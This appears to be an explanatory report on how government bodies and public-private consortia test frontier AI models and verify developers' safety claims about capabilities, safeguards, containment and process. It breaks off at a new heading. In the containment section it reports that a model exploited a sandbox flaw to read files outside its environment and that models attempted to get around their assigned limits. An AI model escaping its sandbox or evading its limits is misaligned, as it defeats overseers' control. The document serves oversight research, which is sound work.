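# Government Roles in Verifying AI Developers' Safety Claims Through Public-Private Consortia

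## What it takes to verify a developer's safety claim

A safety claim is a public statement by a developer of large AI models about the models' dangerous capabilities, safeguards or containment, or about the developer's own safety process. Most safety claims appear in system cards, the long technical documents released with new models, or in risk reports that cover all of a company's models. Verifying a claim means checking it against evidence that the developer does not control alone.

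Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore have taken on parts of this verification work, usually with companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. One arrangement is the public-private consortium, in which a government agency and outside organizations develop test methods under a shared agreement. How much these arrangements can verify depends first on what the claim is about, because different parties hold the evidence for different claims.

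### Four kinds of safety claim

A capability claim concerns what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm with it. Test results are the main evidence, and the tests have to run on a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes weapons tests on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. The developer holds that version and decides who may use it. An outsider with the public product can disprove a claim that the model can't do something dangerous by getting the model to do it, but a refusal is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

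Safeguard claims are about the filters, access rules and monitoring meant to keep malicious users from misusing a capable model. Outsiders can gather more evidence about these claims, because anyone with an account can attack the filters. When Anthropic reports that it has found no critical-severity jailbreak (a technique for getting past the safeguards) in a new model, the strength of that evidence depends on how many skilled people tried to find one and for how long.

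Attacking the product does not show whether its safeguards run everywhere, though. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers, the programs that block dangerous exchanges, had been off for all traffic on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised the risk rating it had published in February from "very low" to "low". An outside tester with an ordinary account would have found the filters working throughout those eleven months. The gap could have been found only in the configuration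 records and contractor transcripts, which Anthropic held.

A developer makes a containment claim when it states that a model stays inside the computing environment, network limits and permissions that its operators set. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than two earlier Anthropic models, and that Anthropic rated every attempt as low severity. The percentage is relative, so a reader also needs the starting rate and the number of trials. Confirming the claim would require the transcripts, the network logs and the settings of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model ran. The developer has most of this evidence, and outside testers have some. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit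 a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. If a model reaches somebody else's systems, the owner of those systems also has logs and can use them to refute a containment claim without the developer's help.

The remaining kind is the process claim, that a company followed its own published safety framework, which sets rules for which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The evidence is dated test records, approvals, drafts and internal messages, almost all of which stay inside the company. Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal Slack channels, documents and code to review a draft of the August risk report. In its published review, the model disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise one of the risk ratings, and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", as The Next Web reported. Readers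 could hardly have discovered either point from the report alone. Even a true process claim can provide little reassurance, because the company writes the framework and may change it.

### A worked case: Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. CB-1 means that a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 means that a model can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon from start to finish without recruiting one.

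Anthropic supports the CB-2 verdict on Opus 5.5 by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The verdict therefore relies on a three-week-old judgment about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic had called the same verdict on a predecessor, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

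The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is mixed. Experts scored the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of three chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. No expert has given any model a 4. Reviewers also found that the model rarely produced novel ideas, overstated what its designs could achieve, and made errors that only knowledgeable users caught.

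A tabletop exercise run by Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, produced contrary evidence. The firm paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the pathologists' plans from the microbiologists', and the best microbiologist team beat one pathologist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts the firm's reading that the microbiologists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario, although the pathologists were better at spotting technical details. This result is uncomfortably close to what the CB-2 definition describes, at least for a defensive problem on paper.

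To confirm the claim about Opus 5.5, an outsider would need the following:

- A fixed threshold. Anthropic reworded this one in 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the change among its policy updates. The old wording covered models that can "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one requires that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The company concedes that its models may give significant uplift to relevant actors, so the same test results might fail one wording and pass the other.
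- The right version of the model, with its safeguards removed and with enough tools and computing time to show what it can do. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises participants generally used an earlier snapshot, which occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions. An outsider would want to check.
- A list of the tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 5.5 itself. The company may skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, for models that do not push the frontier.
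- The material behind the ratings: transcripts, individual scores and the experts' qualifications. Without them nobody can say why one chemist gave a 0 where two others saw a knowledgeable colleague.
- A human yardstick. For one RNA design task the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has results from 57 people, collected since 2018. No public yardstick of that kind covers a whole weapons program, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret.
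- Freedom to publish a conclusion that the developer dislikes.

Anthropic holds or controls everything on this list except the human yardstick. It brought in outside evaluators before the release, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of them, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR (2026) addressed a different question, spending ten business days testing through an online interface whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

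Even with full access, outsiders could refute the claim more easily than confirm it. One well-documented success by a team of generalists could refute it, but after any number of failures, a better prompt, a longer run or a more patient team might still have succeeded. Testers also can't run the decisive experiment, because it would mean building a weapon. They use stand-ins such as the crop-disease exercise, then argue about how well these match the real task. A careful outsider could at most conclude that the evidence supports the claim and that competent people searched for contrary evidence and did not find it.

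### The vocabulary of assessment

Public debate often blurs the distinction between evaluations and audits. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model does or can do. The experts' sessions with Mythos 5.1 were evaluations. An audit reviews whether a company did what a rule or its own framework requires, such as whether it finished its biological tests before release. A company can pass an audit with a dangerous model if the rule is weak, or fail one with a harmless model because it skipped the required steps.

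Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organization meets a specified requirement. The requirement must be precise enough for two competent assessors to reach the same result, and CB-2, which refers to what a "world-leading" specialist could do, is not nearly that precise. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do a defined kind of assessment. The accreditor examines the laboratory or auditor but does not vouch for each product the laboratory tests. A license is a government's revocable permission to carry on an activity. A state could license private verifiers of AI companies and make accreditation a condition of the license.

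Standards bodies also distinguish checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the developer assesses itself, as Anthropic did when it ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. In a second-party check, the tester has an interest in using the product. Deloitte Consulting, for example, tested Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 on its own code reviews and found that they caught 72% and 56% of known bugs, respectively. Customers' tests are often good, but a buyer has little reason to check whether the product would help a stranger make a weapon. In a third-party check, the tester is independent of the developer and has no interest in using the product.

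Third parties differ in how independent they are. METR worked on Opus 5.5 without pay, drafted its own summary and then let Anthropic review and edit the text. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. In exchange for this deeper access, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before it was published. Third parties can also examine documents, which is often the only way to check a claim about a developer's processes. For a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in March, METR (2026) received the unredacted text. To judge how independent a third-party report is, readers need to know who paid, who chose the access and who could change the wording.

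### What governments can do

A government body can take five roles in this work:

| Role | What the body does | What it contributes to verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convener | Brings developers, researchers and users together to work on shared problems | Common methods and definitions, but no verdict on a particular model |
| Tester | Runs evaluations itself, usually by agreement with the developer | Direct evidence about capabilities and safeguards |
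| Writer of standards | Turns test methods into published guidelines or contributes drafts to standards bodies | A requirement against which others can check |
| Licensor of verifiers | Decides which private bodies may assess developers, and on what terms | Some assurance that the assessor is competent and independent |
| Regulator | Sets legal duties, demands information and penalizes violations | Access to evidence that a developer would rather keep |

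The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods, guidelines and reference materials for industry. It has no regulatory powers. In AI, it mainly convenes a research consortium and writes standards. It also runs a long-standing program that accredits laboratories.

NIST's center for testing frontier models has had three names. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (Expansión, *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno*, 2026). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President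 Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the new name doesn't indicate how capable the models are. Croxton's *Super Intelligence* (2026) treats his usage as an attempt to rebrand the field with an existing term of art. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, and coordinates with defense, energy and intelligence agencies, according to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

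The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Like CAISSI, it has no regulatory powers.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model and impose fines, which makes the Office the only regulator among these four bodies. None of the four licenses private verifiers of AI developers.

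### Why public bodies, and why private partners

Developers already hire or invite outside evaluators, and Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) what role that leaves for government testing. One role is judging whether a model's advice would help build a novel weapon. This requires people who know how weapons programs succeed and fail, and much of that knowledge is classified. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) says that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may take part. It also says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

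Funding also affects an evaluator's independence. A private evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to please them, and even an unpaid one needs their permission to begin. The Associated Press noted in November 2026 that the big AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or forgo their evaluations altogether. An agency with its own appropriation does not need developers' business, but it has other dependencies. The same report cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI to report to it informally, and critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry. CAISSI's official tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, an awkward duty for an office that assesses American companies.

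The strongest reason for a government role is legal authority. Anthropic chose to disclose whatever the public has seen of the configuration records showing the filters were off, the raw expert scores, and the internal argument over a risk rating. Only a state can compel disclosure from a company that refuses. A government-run tester does not automatically have that power, and CAISSI, which works through voluntary agreements, lacks it.

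Governments need private partners because most of the relevant skill is outside government. Anthropic's biological tests drew on SecureBio, Signature Science, Deloitte, Dyno Therapeutics and Frontier Design Group, and an agency would take years to assemble the same range of specialists and human baselines. Developers also have the computing resources to run the largest models and engineers who know how to get the best performance out of them. A test that doesn't get that performance understates the danger.

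Verification also has to be fast. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and an agency that had to recruit experts, write a test and negotiate access from scratch each time would deliver its findings after the developer had already replaced the model. Much of this preparation has to be done before the model exists, which is the practical reason for a standing partnership.

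## How a government research consortium works

In a government research consortium, outside organizations sign an agreement with a public laboratory and work with its staff on shared technical problems. The NIST consortium grew from about 200 members in 2024 to more than 280, including several of the companies whose safety claims need checking. Members work on definitions, templates and draft methods, and can do much of this work before a particular model exists. The consortium does not evaluate its members' models.

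### From public notice to membership

NIST opened the consortium on 2 November 2023 with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. The Biden administration had announced the US AI Safety Institute the day before, and NIST (2023) called the consortium "a core element" of the institute. NIST first asked for applications by 2 December but accepted them until 15 January 2024, and received more than 600. The consortium had more than 200 members when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on 8 February 2024, and NIST kept admitting organizations that had applied before the deadline.

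An organization applies by sending a letter of interest that states the role it wants, its expertise, and the products, services or data it would use in the work. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes to complete. NIST treats nothing in the letter as proprietary, so an applicant has good reason to leave out unpublished test results.

NIST then screens the applicants under its internal procedures and selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It has announced no quota for evaluators, universities or critics of the industry. Foreign organizations may apply, but individuals may not. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026), a member organization must name every participant in its agreement, even those who help informally or briefly. A new team member can't take part until NIST returns a signed amendment.

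### What the agreement covers

The agreement is a CRADA (cooperative research and development agreement), the contract under which a US federal laboratory works with outside partners. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act sets the general terms for all CRADAs. A laboratory may contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not pay its partners. The partners may contribute all of these as well as money. If a partner's employee invents something during the joint work, the government receives a license to use it for its own purposes.

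The Act also protects a partner's trade secrets from disclosure and lets the laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. A developer can therefore show NIST material that it would not publish. But the public can't inspect that material, so it can't serve as public evidence for a safety claim.

NIST expects members of this consortium to contribute expertise, models, data or products, project infrastructure, and meeting space. Under its public list of contributions, a developer does not have to provide its newest model, a version without safeguards, or the internal records behind a system card. NIST also does not promise to use what members offer.

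The laboratory can't pay its partners, so participation is relatively more expensive for small organizations. A company with thousands of employees can spare several for a task group, while a nonprofit with ten needs outside funding for its staff's hours. The membership list is therefore a poor guide to who does the work.

### Who joined, and what they contributed

The consortium's first members included technology companies such as Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, but also Bank of America, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation (NIST, 2024). Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also belong to the consortium, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

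NIST published members' statements about why they had joined, some of which show a stake in the outcome. Amazon's David Zapolsky wrote that the company wanted to "help inform international standards in the interest of our customers". BABL AI, which audits algorithms for bias and safety, saw its business as a match for the search for a measurement science. Citadel AI, a Japanese startup that sells testing software, offered the consortium its technology, and Civic Hacker promised staff, software, prototypes and memos. Elizabeth Barnes, the head of METR, wanted to advance evaluation science. General praise is far more common in the statements than specific offers.

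There is much less public evidence of what members delivered. NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop reported in May 2026 that the agency had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. On its current application page, NIST promises a complete list of activities, with goals and outcomes, only to members.

One public output came from a January 2025 workshop where about 140 experts discussed how to classify the tools that AI agents use. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or filling in web forms, as well as producing text. The participants proposed seven ways to classify the tools but did not settle on one. These included classifying by what a tool does, how much harm it could enable, whether its effects are reversible, and how easily somebody can monitor it.

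In August 2025, NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* turned the discussion into two taxonomies. One sorts tools by purpose: perceiving the environment, reasoning, or acting on it. The other sorts agents by what their tools may change and by whether they work in a trusted environment:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained writing | Free writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | Answering from a fixed set of retrieved documents | Using one application's interface | Coding in a trusted repository |
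| Untrusted | Research on the open internet | Operating a web browser | Operating a whole computer |

The second taxonomy helps with the containment claims discussed earlier. When a developer reports that a model rarely tried to get around its limits, readers need to know what the limits were. A model that controls an internet-connected computer has far more opportunity to break out than one that can only read trusted documents. Two developers that used this taxonomy could at least report results for comparable conditions.

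The taxonomies contain no test procedure, pass mark or result for a named model, and NIST presented them as a starting point for others to adapt. Publishing them took about seven months. NIST credited the consortium's members collectively, so an outside reader cannot tell which organization proposed or opposed an idea.

### A new name and purpose

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and said it would concentrate on AI measurement, innovation and adoption. The new goals include building an "AI evaluation ecosystem", investing in AI-enabled science, and promoting American AI technology. FedScoop traced the change to a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

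NIST also reopened the consortium to new members. In June 2025, seventeen months after applications had closed, NIST was still not accepting new letters of interest (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*, 2023), so any evaluation company founded in the meantime had to wait. Under NIST's May notice (2026), organizations can apply at any time, and NIST expects to review applications about twice a year. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. By the end of July, NIST had sent drafts of the amendment to all original members with active agreements, and it expected work to "resume in earnest" in August.

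The expertise that NIST requests has also changed. In 2023 its examples included responsible AI, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, which study a system together with the people and institutions around it. The application page, as updated in October 2026, omits all three but lists security vulnerabilities, testing methods and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits and abilities. NIST now uses the term "super intelligence" for the whole subject on that page, in line with an executive order on federal agencies' wording.

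The new purpose could help or hinder verification. Promoting adoption gives NIST a reason to improve the tests, because companies are more likely to adopt AI if they trust the results. But a group meant to promote American AI also has a reason to avoid methods that make American models look dangerous. The task groups' output will show more clearly than the mission statement which reason has more influence.

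### The task groups

NIST announced six task groups in May. The last column of this table gives the most plausible use of each group's work in checking safety claims, though NIST does not promise these uses.

| Task group | Planned work | Possible use in verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Preliminary standards for judging whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | A common procedure for different testers |
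| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | A tool kit for NIST's program on assessing AI's risks and impacts | More consistent judgments about which outputs are harmful or wrong |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranked list of gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Warnings about claims that current tests can't support |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack, developed with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm | Methods for testing safeguards |
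| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Test reports that readers can compare |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Exchange of approaches to measuring AI's effect on these risks | Better tests of claims about weapons capabilities |

The chemical and biological group, restarted from the original consortium, is the most directly relevant to claims such as Anthropic's CB-2 verdict. But its stated task is to "share insights", so it may improve the next expert exercise or tabletop study without publishing a method that outsiders can use. Publishing everything would also be unwise, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge can contain some of that knowledge.

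The documentation group's work is more modest but could have a wider effect. A good card for a test would state which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how many trials they ran and what the starting rate was. The last two would have helped readers of Anthropic's 85% figure for Claude Opus 5.5. A completed card would still be the developer's account, so somebody would have to check it against the transcripts.

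None of the six descriptions mentions containment. NIST later created Task Group 8, which covers agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, apparently between the end of July and October. The group is not on the list in the FAQs that NIST updated on 30 July 2026, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that by October its members had given feedback on federal practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation.

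In November, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* still described Task Group 8 as something NIST planned to convene, which complicates this dating. The article was summarizing a report that NIST released in early November about a workshop held on 14 May (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST may have written the passage months before publication, or it may have recruited members and asked for their comments before the group formally met.

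According to MeriTalk, Task Group 8 would bring together organizations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks to discuss how to respond to incidents. Participants in the May workshop had warned that responders need to see into deployed systems and get useful evidence. If the group can agree on which records a developer should keep when an agent runs for hours or days, investigators will have records to check a containment claim against. The developer would still control those records unless an agreement or a law gave others access.

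### Why membership verifies nothing

The amended CRADA restricts what members may say in public about the consortium. They may use a short text from NIST, which states that the member is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science. It also states that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium" and does not endorse what members contribute. In the FAQs, NIST tells members to make no further public statements and warns that it will take "appropriate action" against those who do.

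A developer's membership shows that NIST accepted its application and that the developer signed a contract and agreed to contribute something. It does not show what the developer's model can do, whether its safeguards work, or whether the company followed its safety framework.

The required wording makes it harder for developers to imply that membership is an endorsement. Without it, a developer could write "working with NIST on AI safety" in a system card. The phrase would be true for any active member, but many readers would take it for approval.

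The same rule also discourages criticism. On NIST's account of the rule, a university researcher who thought a task group had dropped a useful test under pressure could not simply tell the public. Members must send NIST drafts of outside articles, such as op-eds, and the consortium's staff then arrange review and clearance. Members may reshare information about NIST's AI work on social media only if NIST published it first. Companies that want to avoid embarrassment lose little from these rules, but evaluators and academics lose more because they build their reputations partly on open criticism.

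NIST could keep the ban on implied endorsements and still permit signed dissents or publish minutes of task group meetings.

The consortium contributes to verification by supplying methods to people outside it. If the chemical and biological group agreed on how to recruit experts for an uplift trial, score their plans and report disagreement among graders, a government tester could use that protocol on a model it received under a separate agreement. A private laboratory could do the same, or a standards body could develop the protocol further. Whoever used the protocol would have to get access to a model, run the trial and take responsibility for the result.

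### Do developers soften the methods they help to write?

Developers have clear reasons to prefer lenient methods, since a test that costs less, takes less time and produces fewer alarming results makes it easier to release a model. They can influence a method without openly arguing for a weak one, for example by leaving an awkward question off the agenda, insisting that a demanding procedure is impractical, or supplying the examples around which everyone else designs the test. This influence is possible because consortium members provide the staff, the systems and much of the practical knowledge. Task Group 8 is the most exposed, because the organizations that build the most capable agents will help decide what counts as adequate monitoring of those agents.

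Several things limit the risk. Developers compete, so a company with strong safeguards may want a demanding test that its rivals would fail. Banks, hospitals and state agencies that buy AI systems want to know about defects. Auditors and makers of testing software have a financial interest in more testing, including tests that bring in revenue without finding much. The consortium's zero drafts also go to private standards bodies, where others can revise them.

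No public document shows a developer weakening a method in the NIST consortium. This is weak evidence of good behavior, because the public has almost no record of who proposed what. To determine whether a developer weakened a method, an outsider would need successive drafts, the members' comments on them and the reasons for each change. The tool taxonomies could have been a small test case if NIST had published the proposals from its workshop with their authors' names.

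Developers left out of a consortium could still set lenient tests. Without a shared method, each company applies its own, as Anthropic did when it changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in 2026. A public definition written with industry might be somewhat weaker than an independent expert would like, but no single company could change it from one model to the next.

The opposing argument, that methods written without developers will not fit real systems, has some force. Whether an agent can escape its limits depends on how its builders connected the tools, which permissions they set and what the monitoring software records. NIST noted after the workshop that some ways of classifying tools depend on how developers implement them. An outsider who designed a test from published documents alone could easily examine a setting no company uses, or miss the one that matters. Testers who know a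 system poorly may also fail to get its best performance.

The people writing a verification method need information from developers and a chance to try the method on working systems. These needs don't by themselves justify giving developers a veto, or even a vote, over the final text. NIST could ask developers to explain their systems, report errors in a draft and run a pilot, and then let its own staff decide after hearing from independent evaluators. A developer that objected to a requirement could put its reason on record, and others could check the reason if it was technical.

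The case for involving developers in this way is strong for tool classifications, log formats and test procedures, where mistakes about the technology do the most damage. The case is much weaker for thresholds, because they determine how much risk to other people is acceptable, and knowing how a model works does not entitle a company to decide that.

### Singapore's pairing of testers with users

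Singapore has tried a more practical form of collaboration. In 2023, its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both promotes and regulates the digital sector, set up the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for testing AI systems. The foundation's premier members guide its strategy, and the first included Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce, so the influence of large technology companies is at least visible in its formal structure.

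In February 2025 the foundation and the authority began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organizations that were already using generative AI in their products or operations. Each pair had to decide which risks mattered for the organization's application, design tests for those risks and run them on the working system. For example, a hospital that uses AI to summarize medical records needs to know whether the summaries omit or invent clinical facts, and a general benchmark for language models does not measure that.

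The foundation published its findings in May 2025. Participants found that the relevant risks depended heavily on context and that suitable test data rarely existed, so they often had to create it. Many applications retrieve documents and select passages before writing a response. Testers learned more when they could examine these intermediate steps, because checking only the final answer could miss the cause of a failure. Participants also used language models to grade outputs, because people could not read them all, but the models needed careful instructions and human checks.

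The pilot supports part of the argument that methods need contact with real systems. Testers found data and design problems that they could hardly have foreseen from a written standard. However, they got access to these systems mostly through the organizations that deployed the applications, and they did not need the developers of the underlying models to write the tests. This supports keeping cooperation separate from control, although the deployers had their own reasons to want a favorable result.

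The pilot is seriously limited as a template for verifying frontier developers because its testers examined particular applications, such as chatbots and document summarizers. Testing whether a hospital summarizer is reliable doesn't show whether the underlying model could help design a weapon. Testing for that ability would require the developer's cooperation and a version of the model with its safeguards removed. A firm that deploys the model through an ordinary commercial account can't provide either.

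## How governments test models under agreements with developers

CAISI, NIST's center for testing frontier models, gets access to unreleased models through separate agreements with their developers, outside the consortium. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST. The public has seen few of the results. Most of the assessments the center has published since 2025 concern Chinese models that anyone can download, which it could test without an agreement.

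### The agreements

The 2024 agreements were memorandums of understanding, which set out how the parties intend to cooperate and usually create few enforceable duties. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the center would receive major new models before and after release and do joint research with each company on measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

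When NIST announced the three new agreements in May 2026, it said the center had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. According to a Microsoft statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, the company's agreement covers tests of its frontier models, assessments of safeguards, and help with national-security and large-scale public-safety risks. Microsoft also signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

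According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it might impose on a model after a bad result. The clearest public outline comes from slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee in March. Under the memorandums, the center gets access to models before and after release, shares its results confidentially, and receives a waiver of the developer's terms of service. Without the waiver, a tester who tried to jailbreak the model could violate those terms.

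The same slides list a second set of partners, including METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. These organizations work with the center under CRADAs and data agreements, which give it access to private benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and let it share improved versions. The center can therefore test a company's model with questions that another organization wrote and the company has never seen.

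### One test from start to finish

No public record follows a single evaluation all the way through, but NIST and the developers have described most of the steps.

The developer first gives the center access to the model, often before release, but not necessarily a copy of it. The center sent its questions through cloud services when it tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for its July 2026 report on a Chinese competitor, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. (Its publications from before the autumn renaming use its older name, CAISI.) With this kind of access, the developer or its cloud provider keeps the model and could in principle see the test.

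The two sides also have to agree on which safeguards to switch off. Commercial models have at least two layers of safeguards. System-level safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers, that inspect requests and answers. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. For that report, CAISI measured the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards disabled but the trained refusals still in place. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do for someone who had removed both layers. The "helpful-only" version described earlier comes closer to that condition.

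CAISI's mandate largely determines what it tests for. NIST tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Agreements can cover other subjects, and OpenAI's work with the center grew in 2025 to include the security of OpenAI's agents. But the mandate does not mention whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and nothing public suggests that the center checks this.

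Tests that draw on classified knowledge need secure facilities and people with clearances. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, and other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the center set up in November 2024 and chairs. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency), Energy and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists radiological and nuclear security, cyber, chemical and biological risks, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects. Members contribute experts and equipment and can run joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

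The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). These laboratories already employ nuclear, chemical and biological specialists. A chemist there can judge whether a model's answer would fail in practice, and why, without telling the company the reason.

The center then gives its results to the developer in confidence, to help improve the safeguards and the test methods. TRAINS also aims, according to NIST's slides, to distribute findings to national-security agencies for use in their own work. Testing can therefore inform the developer and several agencies without telling customers or outside researchers anything.

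### What a developer may refuse

The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to sign one. The texts are not public, so it is unclear what a company can still refuse after signing. CAISI has no power to compel a company to submit a particular model, remove its safeguards or deliver it early enough for a proper test. NIST says developers "frequently" reduce or remove safeguards for the tests, which implies that they sometimes don't. The public descriptions mention no obligation to fix what the testers find or to delay a release until they finish.

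The center's influence over developers comes mainly from being useful to them. It offers free testing by people with access to classified knowledge, and a company that left the program would have to explain why. These incentives have attracted most of the leading American developers, but they may not be enough when a test result threatens an expensive launch. Because test results are confidential, the public could not tell whether a developer had ignored a bad one.

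The count of 40 evaluations shows that the center is active, but not how many dangerous capabilities it found or how many releases changed as a result. An evaluation might be a week of automated questions or months of work by a team of experts, and NIST has not given a breakdown. Because access is voluntary, a developer could also have withheld its most worrying model, and the count would not show this.

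### Testing without exposing confidential data

In these tests, developers want to prevent their models from being copied, and testers want to keep their questions secret because developers could train future models on them. The law may also bar testers from sharing questions about weapons.

In March 2026 the center signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source software for computing on data that stays with its owner. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the work as research on evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must remain confidential. NIST has not reported testing any frontier models under the agreement.

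OpenMined has reported a pilot with Google DeepMind in which the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. They used unreleased prompts from the Singapore institute and from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. The test ran inside enclaves, sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator should be unable to read. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers. OpenMined calls this the first double-blind evaluation of such a model. Anthropic and UK AISI ran an earlier trial in 2024 using only an old public model, GPT-2, and part of a public biology dataset.

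If the method works for larger models, it would remove one of the developers' better reasons for refusing access, as well as the tester's worry about leaked questions. But the tester would still need a reliable way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Running a fixed list of prompts is also much simpler than running an agent for hours on a simulated network, which is how UK AISI now tests the strongest models for hacking skill.

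### Checking the scores of Chinese models

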